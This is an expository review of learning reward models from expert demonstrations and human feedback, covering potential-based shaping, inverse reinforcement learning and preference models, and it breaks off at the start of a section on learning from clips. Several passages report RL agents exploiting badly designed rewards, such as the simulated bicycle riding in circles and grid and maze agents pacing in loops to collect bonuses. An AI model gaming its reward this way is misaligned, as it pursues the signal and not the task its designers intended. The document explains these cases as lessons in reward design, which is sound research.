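# Learning reward models from human feedback and expert demonstrations for reward shaping

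## Reward functions, shaping and the two jobs of a learned reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function sets the reward, a number, for each step the agent takes. Designers have usually written this function by hand, but for many tasks they cannot write a good one, or can write one that gives a reward only at the very end. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn it from people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of an expert doing the task, and infers a reward function under which those examples would be good behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements of behaviour, most often about which of two attempts is better, and fits a reward function to those judgements. Both methods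 produce a reward model, usually a neural network.

A reward model can either add hints to a task that already has a reward, so that the agent learns faster, or serve as the reward for a task that has none. Adding hints is called reward shaping. A theory from 1999 gives exact conditions under which the hints do not change the task.

### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when the agent follows a policy.

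The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away contributes about 37% of its undiscounted value. An optimal policy maximizes expected return.

The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. The action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average from that state. In tasks without discounting (γ = 1), returns might grow without limit. Klassen (2016) rules this out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by assuming that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it receives no reward.

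### Sparse rewards and careless bonuses

A sparse reward arrives rarely, often only at the end of the task, while a dense one arrives at most or all steps. Sparse rewards are easy to specify but slow to learn from. Until the agent has reached the goal once, every trajectory has the same return, so nothing in the data favours one action over another. In a corridor with a single reward 20 steps from the start, an agent that moves left or right at random needs about 400 steps, on average, to find it. If every wrong move sends the agent back to the start, the average rises to about two million. After the first success, a simple learning algorithm credits only the last step, and it needs many more visits to extend that credit to earlier steps. As an example of the scale of training in practice, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*,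 cite OpenAI Five, an agent for the video game Dota 2 that went through 180 years of play per day of training.

Animal trainers have long faced the same difficulty. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers. If the trainer waits for the dog to complete the whole task, there may never be a chance to give it a treat. The trainer therefore rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up. A shaping reward guides a learning agent in the same way. It is an extra reward F that the designer adds to the task's own reward R, so that the agent trains on R + F.

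The extra reward can go wrong in ways that designers do not foresee. The standard example comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help it learn to reach the goal, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward while heading towards the goal and losing nothing while heading away. The learning algorithm was not at fault, because circling was good behaviour under the reward that the designers had written.

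Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) reproduced the failure under controlled conditions in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They trained agents to cross small grid worlds containing a wall or a strip of lava with one gap in it. In one condition, the agent received a bonus for each step closer to the goal and no penalty for a step away from it. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells would earn a discounted reward of about 2, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus.

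### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to charge for the way out exactly what the way in paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do so in general. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives a score to every state, and sets the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ to

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ works like height on a map. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses it on the way down, so a closed loop gives no net gain. The theorem is that R + F then has exactly the same optimal policies as R, a property called policy invariance.

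The proof takes a few lines. Follow any trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the shaping rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so does every later term up to the last. The sum collapses like a telescope, and only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as the trajectory gets longer. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the state where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

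The same calculation also shows that shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. Under any policy, the shaped value of a state is V(s) − Φ(s) and the shaped Q-value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so Φ cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A policy that falls slightly short of the optimum in the shaped task therefore falls short by the same amount in the original, which matters because real training rarely reaches the optimum. Since the cancellation happens within each trajectory, the result also applies to agents that see only part of their surroundings, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out about their own agents.

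The argument does not require Φ to be a good guide. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the ordering of policies staying the same whether or not the potential is correct. A misleading Φ can slow the agent's learning, but it cannot make the wrong behaviour optimal. Later papers extended the scheme to potentials that change during training or depend on the action as well as the state.

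### A corridor, worked through

Suppose an agent in a corridor receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, with no discounting. Let Φ(s) be minus the distance to the goal in steps. A step towards the goal raises Φ by 1, so the shaping reward is +1 and the total reward for the step is 0. A step away lowers Φ by 1, so the shaping reward is −1 and the total is −2.

The totals below are for a goal five steps away. The last column gives the totals with a carelessly chosen bonus instead, the +3 for each step in the right direction that Klassen uses to illustrate the mistake in the bicycle example.

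| Route | Steps | Task reward alone | With potential-based shaping | With +3 per forward step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 5 | −5 | 0 | 10 |
| One step back on the way | 7 | −7 | −2 | 11 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 25 | −25 | −20 | 20 |

Potential-based shaping adds 5, the value of −Φ at the start, to every route's total, so the straight walk stays best. The careless bonus rewards dawdling, and an agent that never arrived could collect it without limit.

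Minus the distance to the goal is also the optimal value of each cell, since an agent d steps away collects a total reward of −d on its way there. Ng and colleagues singled out the optimal value function as a choice of potential. When Φ equals it, every state has an optimal value of zero in the shaped task, and the reward for each step is, on average, the advantage of the action taken. The agent no longer has to work out long-run consequences, because a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2. A designer seldom knows the optimal values but can try to approximate them. In one of their test grids, each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one, so Ng and colleagues divided the distance by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps remaining. They also tried a potential half that size. They report that potentials built on distances and subgoals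 substantially reduced learning time.

### What "necessary" means

In the second half of the theorem, Ng and colleagues proved that the potential form is necessary for policy invariance unless one assumes something further about the task. For every F that does not have this form, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which adding F changes the optimal policy. Such an F may still be harmless in the task at hand.

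An added reward can be harmless without being potential-based. Suppose the agent in the corridor earns a bonus b for each forward step and nothing for a backward one. This reward is not potential-based, whatever the size of b. A detour of one step back and one step forward incurs a penalty of 2 and earns b, so the straight walk remains the best policy if b is below 2, and the agent does better by turning round only if b is above 2. Someone who knows the step penalty can therefore safely use a bonus of 0.5. If the task is unknown, potential-based rewards are the only added rewards guaranteed to be safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) considers known tasks and characterises all the reward changes that preserve each task's optimal policies.

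Preventing loops is not enough to restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus for passing a milestone cannot pile up like a per-step bonus, but it can still change which of two trajectories scores higher.

### Terminal states

In tasks that end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) left over from the telescoping sum does not shrink to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should prefer the second. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, and the state before them has potential 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The agent then does better by choosing the first for any γ above 10/99.

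The leftover term depends on where the trajectory ended, which depends on the agent's actions, so it can change the ranking of policies. Setting Φ to zero at every terminal state removes it. The corridor already met this condition because the distance from the goal to itself is zero. Grześ applies the rule to any state at which a trajectory stops, including one cut off by a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the ordinary potential at the time limit and accepted a small error, at most about 4% of the largest potential after 324 steps.

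When potentials are negative, the zero rule gives a positive shaping reward for ending the episode, even by failing. In the lava task, falling in ended the episode, so the potential rose from a negative value to zero. Halfway along the route, with straight-line distance as the potential, the fatal step earned about +0.5 and the best step towards the goal about +0.12. The guarantee still held, because the shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total whether it ends in lava or at the goal. But early in training an agent has not yet learned what it forgoes by dying, and this potential led to more than twice as many lava deaths in that phase.

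### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives the clearest explanation of why a term that cancels out of every return can still speed up learning. The proof concerns Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After each step, the algorithm adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum.

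Wiewiora compares two learners given the same experience. One starts from some table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward F. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). The shaped learner's update contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because its reward does. The unshaped learner's update contains the same two terms because its estimate for the next state includes Φ(s′) and the estimate it is correcting includes Φ(s). The updates are equal at the first step and, by induction, at every later one. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their Q-values behaves the same with either table. The common rules all do this, including always picking the highest-valued action and picking it most of the time with an occasional random move.

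On this account, potential-based shaping gives the learner a first guess about which states are good. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the equivalence holds only under unrealistically strict conditions, since both learners must see the same sequence of samples. That seems too harsh for learners that store their estimates in a table, because if both choose actions with the same probabilities from the start, they will gather the same experience on average. The objection is stronger for neural networks, because they can't simply be set to Φ and correcting one estimate disturbs others.

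If shaping amounts to an initial guess at the Q-values, a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose initial Q-values are below the true ones may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find a goal, whereas optimistic values keep the search polynomial in deterministic environments. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 follow-up, reports tests on a 25-by-25 grid in which learning speed still depended on the initial Q-values even when Φ was set to the true optimal values. However, Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, built shaped rewards into a method that explores by seeking novelty, and proved that particular choices reduce the amount of experience the agent needs.

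The grid-world experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar are consistent with this. In the lava task, a potential based on the shortest walkable path led to faster learning than no shaping, while one based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, made no detectable difference to learning speed. Both potentials guarantee policy invariance, meaning that shaping does not change which policy is best, but an agent may still fail to find that policy. In the task with a wall, some runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned when the agent could see only a 5-by-5 patch around itself.

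### Supplement or whole objective

All of this theory compares two rewards, R and R + F, so it applies only when there is an R. It therefore matters whether a learned reward is added to R or replaces it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of rewards that change during training, accordingly separates additive shaping from reward replacement.

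A reward model can supplement the task reward. Suppose a robot gets 1 for putting a cup on a shelf, and its designers add a learned signal that scores how promising each intermediate position looks. If they use the learned score as the potential Φ, with zero at terminal states, the theorem applies in full, and the best policy is still the one that shelves the cup even if the model is badly wrong about some positions. If they add the score directly to each step's reward, they lose this guarantee even though they have kept the task reward. Randløv and Alstrøm added a bonus to the task reward in this way, and their agent went in circles.

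A reward model used as the whole objective does not have this protection. The agent trains on the learned reward R̂ alone, so R̂ determines the optimal policy, and a mistake in the model can change the task as well as slow the agent down. The theorem would still apply if the error R̂ − R, where R is the true reward, had the potential form. But nobody can check this without knowing R, and people use R̂ as a replacement because they have no usable R.

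Writers use the word "shaping" for both jobs, which hides the difference. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *TEXT2REWARD*, call inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning "potential solutions to reward shaping" ("potential" here means "possible"). By shaping they mean designing any reward function that guides an agent efficiently. They cite Ng, Harada and Russell for the word, although the 1999 guarantee covers only adding a term of a particular form to a reward that stays in place. To tell which job a paper means, a reader can remove the learned term and check whether the agent still has a reward to maximise. If it doesn't, the guarantee does not apply.

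## Inferring a reward from expert demonstrations

Demonstrations can train an agent without any reward. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, in which the learner adjusts its policy to make the expert's recorded action more probable in each recorded state. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the objective as maximising the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning on the recordings alone, so the agent never has to act while it learns.

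A cloned policy with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. After a mistake, the agent may be in a state that the expert never visited. The recordings don't show what to do there, so another mistake becomes more likely. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) attribute cloning's tendency to succeed only with large amounts of data to this compounding of errors.

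IRL instead infers a reward from the recordings, and the agent then trains on that reward. The reward ranks whole trajectories, so an agent that has made a mistake can still work out the best way to recover. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. The trade-off between keeping a safe distance, keeping up speed and staying in a good lane carries over from one drive to the next, but the traffic changes, so replaying an expert's trajectory would not work. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but do not believe they could write that trade-off down. Of the two methods, only IRL produces a reward, which a designer could then use for shaping.

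### Too many answers

Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a year after they and Harada published the shaping theorem. The main difficulty is that many rewards fit any demonstration. A reward of zero everywhere fits them all because it makes every behaviour optimal. Doubling a reward that fits gives another, and so, by the shaping theorem, does adding a shaping term based on any potential function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

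Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That rules out the zero reward, under which all policies tie. Later methods replaced this heuristic with other principles for choosing a reward.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng showed how a learner can perform about as well as an expert without identifying the expert's reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. In their driving example, the features include which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of expected discounted totals of each feature under π. If the learner's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, their expected returns differ by at most ε for any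 weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

The algorithm searches for such a policy as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature totals from the demonstrations, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below ε.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights by reinforcement learning, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

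The result is a list of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or have the agent draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen to bring the average feature totals close to the expert's.

In a driving simulator, one of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that meant hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style, and most of the weights made sense. For example, the weight on collisions was −0.08 for the "nice" style and +0.23 for the nasty one. But the guarantee covers only performance, and the weights can mislead anyone who reuses them. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane throughout, so the demonstration gave no evidence of a preference between the left and right lanes. The algorithm still gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51.

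### Maximum entropy

Many different mixtures of behaviour can produce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by taking the probability distribution over paths that matches the expert's totals and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. It has the form

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Here ζ is a path, f_ζ is the vector of feature counts along it, θ is the vector of reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore assigns some probability to mistakes by the expert, but less to mistakes that lose more reward.

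To learn the weights, one looks for the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of a demonstration's probability is θ·f_ζ − log Z(θ). Its gradient, averaged over the demonstrations, is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ,

where f̃ is the expert's average feature count and the sum is the average that the model expects under the current weights. If the expert collects more of a feature than the model expects, the weight of that feature goes up. Learning stops when the two averages match. The zero reward is no longer a universal answer, because it makes all paths equally likely and so fits only an expert who picks paths at random.

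Suppose a driver has three routes to work and, over ten mornings, takes them seven times, twice and once.

| Route | Miles | Turns | Driver's share | Model, weights at zero | Model, after one step | Model, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 70% | 33% | 53% | 70% |
| B | 3 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 29% | 20% |
| C | 6 | 2 | 10% | 33% | 18% | 10% |

The driver averages 3.3 miles and 2.6 turns. With both weights at zero, the model's averages are 4 miles and 3 turns, so the gradient is 3.3 − 4 = −0.7 for miles and 2.6 − 3 = −0.4 for turns. Adding half the gradient to the weights gives −0.35 per mile and −0.2 per turn. The routes now have rewards of −1.45, −2.05 and −2.5. Their exponentials are 0.235, 0.129 and 0.082, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the sixth column. The model's averages are now 3.55 miles and 2.87 turns, and the next gradient is about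 −0.25 and −0.27. Further steps bring the weights to about −0.65 per mile and −0.42 per turn, so this driver dislikes an extra mile about as much as one and a half extra turns. The model reproduces the driver's shares exactly here because there are only three routes, but on a real map it matches only the average feature counts.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted such a model to 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. They then tested it on trips not used for fitting, giving it only the start and end of each trip. The model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The formula above is exact when the outcome of each action is certain, as on a road map. For tasks with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

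### A classifier as the reward

Weighted sums of hand-picked features limit what a reward can express. Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward in IRL can be any function of state and action, a policy trained on the inferred reward takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does, with later steps discounted. Inferring a reward and then training on it therefore amounts to matching the learner's distribution of behaviour to the expert's. But an exact match is useless in practice, because most pairs of state and action never appear in a small set of recordings, and the learner would have to avoid them all.

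Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning, replaces the exact match with a classifier D(s, a), which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert. In each round of training, the learner acts for a while, the classifier trains on pairs from both sources, and the learner takes a small reinforcement learning step with −log D(s, a) as its reward. With the best possible classifier, the reward is higher for actions the learner takes less often than the expert does. If the learner takes an action in some state three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If the expert takes it three times as often as the learner, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39.

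Ho and Ermon tested the adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, in which a humanoid figure learns to move in three dimensions, it matched the expert's performance with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60% of that performance. On the Reacher task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial method. The experts in these tests were agents trained on each task's true reward, so we can learn little from the results about imitating flawed human experts.

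The reward this method learns may not be reusable after training. If the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best classifier can only guess, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 everywhere. A new agent trained on that reward would learn nothing about the expert's goal. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not classify the method as fully IRL because it does not recover the reward function. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later variant, adversarial IRL, which gives the classifier a particular structure so that a reward can be extracted after training.

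### States the expert never visits

All these methods learn from the difference between what the expert does and what the learner does, so they learn little about places where neither goes. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) encountered this problem in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*. They used 25,000 samples of urban driving by 13 drivers in Milton Keynes, England, to train a neural network to turn laser scans of the surroundings into a map of where a vehicle can safely drive. They trained it with the maximum-entropy gradient, using visits to each location in place of feature counts. Even in this large dataset, stairs, slopes and underpasses were scarce.

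The learned maps also showed false obstacles starting about 13 metres from the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstrated trajectories. The planning algorithm used in training explored beyond that distance, but no demonstration went that far. The expert therefore had fewer visits there than the learner, so training lowered the reward even where the terrain was clear.

Wulfmeier and colleagues reduced the problem by first training the network to reproduce a hand-written cost map, which covers the whole area, and then refining the network on demonstrations. The combined model was better at telling passable trajectories from collisions. It also learned that slopes are passable and stairs are not, although the hand-written rule could get both wrong. However, a person still had to write rules to supply some of what the demonstrations lacked, which IRL was meant to avoid.

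### The wrong model of mistakes

Inferring a reward from imperfect behaviour requires a model of how the expert errs. Ziebart and colleagues show how much the choice of model matters with the example of a driver who has three equally good routes. Two routes share the same first stretch of road, and the third branches off at the start. In the maximum-entropy model, the driver chooses among whole routes, so each has a probability of one third. In an alternative that other researchers had used, the driver chooses one turning at a time, based on the best route still available after it. Both options at the first turning are equally good, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

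The two models can infer different rewards from the same behavior. Suppose a driver uses each of the three routes a third of the time. Under the maximum-entropy model, the routes are equally good. Under the turn-by-turn model, the driver picks the shared road twice as often as the separate route, so the separate route must be worse by log 2, or about 0.69 units of reward. The recordings support both conclusions, and we can't tell from them how the driver chooses. On the taxi data, the choice of model mattered less. The turn-by-turn model's predicted routes shared 77% of their distance with the actual routes, against 79% for maximum entropy. But similar predictions do not guarantee similar rewards, and a designer would carry the reward over to a new task.

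### Experts who fall short, or are still learning

Maximum-entropy IRL tolerates occasional mistakes, but it learns to reward a mistake that most experts share, because it gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about one portal and walked past the rest. The paper measures how far the truly best behaviour falls short of the optimum under the learned reward, so zero is perfect. Maximum-entropy IRL scored 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with 20, who between them knew every portal. Adding demonstrators hardly helped because nearly all of them did the wrong thing at any given portal.

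Kim and colleagues' own method also requires an upper limit, for each demonstrator, on how far that person's return may fall below the best possible. It keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can therefore only rule rewards out, and other demonstrators, however numerous, do not weaken the evidence from the one person who knows a particular portal. Useless rewards, such as the same number everywhere, also pass this test, so they select the reward under which the demonstrators do best relative to a deliberately poor baseline policy, much as Ng and Russell had suggested. On the grid, the score improved from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20.

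Kim and colleagues also proved that the surviving rewards can narrow to those that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to it. For this to happen, the limits must be loose enough to keep the true reward and tight enough to exclude the wrong ones. For every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator must already be close to the limit and exceed it under that reward. Someone who knew the demonstrators' shortcomings this precisely would already know a good deal about the task. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

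In a second test, they trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of the five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote dummy calls for the others. The model trained with their method scored the correct answer above a slightly flawed one 70% of the time. The model trained with maximum entropy did so 32% of the time, worse than guessing.

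People may also be learning the task while someone records them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person, which depends on how the person learns. If the only guarantee is that the learner's average shortfall per step approaches zero, an observer can work out the best action but in general nothing more. The proof uses the example of someone who picks the same action every time. The record would look the same whether that action was the only one with any reward or all the actions were equally good.

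Another kind of learner keeps making mistakes, but makes large ones less often than small ones, as in the maximum-entropy model. An observer can then infer the sizes of the rewards, as well as their order, from how often the learner picks each action. If the learner picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how consistently it picks better actions, an action chosen twice as often as another has a reward higher by log 2 divided by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's average error shrinks over time even though the learner's early choices rest on wrong estimates, because later choices come to outnumber them. In tasks with more than one state, the method recovers Q-values, up to a constant in each state, rather than rewards.

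An expert who never errs is therefore less informative than one whose errors follow a regular pattern. This advantage depends on knowing the pattern, including β, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues themselves doubt that this model captures the limits of human reasoning. A person who chose exactly in proportion to exp(βR) would have to know the rewards perfectly and still fail to act on them.

### The inner loop

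IRL requires repeated computation as well as demonstrations. The expert's term in the gradient is fixed once the demonstrations are recorded, but the learner's term depends on the current reward, so the algorithm must recompute it after every update. Most methods therefore solve a reinforcement learning problem inside a loop. In the driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations for each driving style, and each iteration required finding an optimal policy for a new set of weights.

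Listing every path on a road map is impossible because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues use two sweeps instead. The first works backwards from the destination, sums the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that can follow each turning, and converts the sums into probabilities for each choice. The second works forwards from the origin, using these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each road segment. Both sweeps require a complete model of where each action leads. Wulfmeier and colleagues likewise solve a planning problem in every training iteration.

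The adversarial method does not fully solve the inner problem before each update, and it needs no model of the environment. Ho and Ermon report that few demonstrations were enough, but that the method needed about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward. They suggest starting from a cloned policy to reduce this interaction, since cloning requires none.

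Some methods avoid interaction. On the grid, Kim and colleagues replaced the loop with a single linear programme, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. With 400 cells and five actions, it has 2,400 unknowns. For larger problems, they train neural networks on recorded data alone. As Sun and van der Schaar point out, such offline methods cannot find out what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, which brings back the problem of coverage. Language models are easier in this respect because each action adds text to what is already there, so the next state is always known, and practice requires computation but no trials in the outside world.

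## Inferring a reward from human feedback

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can demonstrate the task. People who cannot fly a helicopter or steer a robot with a dozen joints can often still tell whether the machine is performing well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback infers a reward from these judgements.

### Live approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, present TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER treats each key press as a numeric label for what the agent has just done. The agent fits a model Ĥ(s, a) to predict the number the trainer would give for action a in state s, and always takes the action with the highest prediction. The model does not change when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may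 have looked away or left satisfied with the agent's behavior.

Unlike an ordinary agent, which adds up future reward, a TAMER agent does not add up future approval, because Knox and Stone argue that the trainer already considers long-term consequences. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of checkers. The game's own reward comes only at the end, but a trainer can disapprove of a bad move at once, even if it loses no pieces, because it will lead to trouble later. The learned feedback model Ĥ is therefore closer to a Q-value than to a reward, and fitting it is supervised learning.

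Some difficulty remains because people take time to react. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth between two hills to climb one, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

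Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. In the third game of the trainers' third attempt, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines. The other learning methods that Knox and Stone tabulated cleared five or fewer in their third game, although two of them cleared more than 300,000 after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the TAMER agents outperformed a well-tuned ordinary learner for five episodes before that learner caught up.

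Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, explain this pattern by calling human feedback "rich in information yet flawed" and the task reward "informationally poor yet flawless". Trainers mark actions as good or bad with each key press, but they make mistakes, get bored and settle for mediocre performance. The task reward cannot be wrong, because it defines the task. They then trained agents on both signals at once. In the original TAMER, human approval is the only objective, so Bahrpeyma classifies it as reward replacement, although Knox and Stone call it shaping, in the animal trainer's sense.

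Using Ĥ as the reward for an ordinary learner could make it go in loops, as in the bicycle example. If a trainer approves of steps towards a goal and ignores steps away, an agent that looks only one step ahead walks to the goal, but one that adds up future approval gets more by pacing back and forth. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested this in a 30-cell maze, where 86.6% of trainers gave feedback that made the total reward around some loop positive. Performance collapsed as the agents gave more weight to future reward. Far-sighted agents learned well when reaching the goal sent them back to the start and the session continued.

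Trainers' standards also change. Knox and colleagues conjectured that people train agents as they would a dog, rewarding improvement more than quality. The same action would then earn less approval as the agent improves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the COACH method alongside TAMER as a forerunner of current practice. COACH uses approval to adjust the agent's advantages, which fits a trainer with rising standards because the advantage of a good action shrinks as the agent takes it more regularly. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) instead converts live ratings into comparisons between moments close together in time, so the trainer's standards have little time to change between them.

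### The Bradley–Terry model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two short clips of an agent and asked which was better. They chose comparisons because they had found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

To learn from the answers, they needed a formula connecting rewards to choices. Let R̂(σ) be the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of a segment σ. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 as

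P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp R̂(σ₁) / [exp R̂(σ₁) + exp R̂(σ₂)].

This probability equals 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference R̂(σ₁) − R̂(σ₂), so adding the same amount to both totals does not change it. The formula, known as the logistic function, has the same form as the maximum-entropy model with only two paths. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the odds that one beats the other.

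The reward model trains by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −[μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)].

If the person chose the first segment, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person judged the segments equally good, both are ½. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that the person could not compare.

Suppose the model predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 for the three steps of one clip and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for those of another. The totals are 2 and 1, so their difference Δ is 1 and the model gives a probability of 0.73 that a person will choose the first clip. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ is −0.27 after the first answer, so training raises Δ, and 0.73 after the second, so training lowers it. If people choose the first clip 73% of the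 time, these changes cancel on average and Δ stays at 1. The model thus learns the size of a difference in reward from how often people disagree about which clip is better. If everyone always chose the first clip, Δ would keep growing until something else in the training limited it.

### Learning from clips

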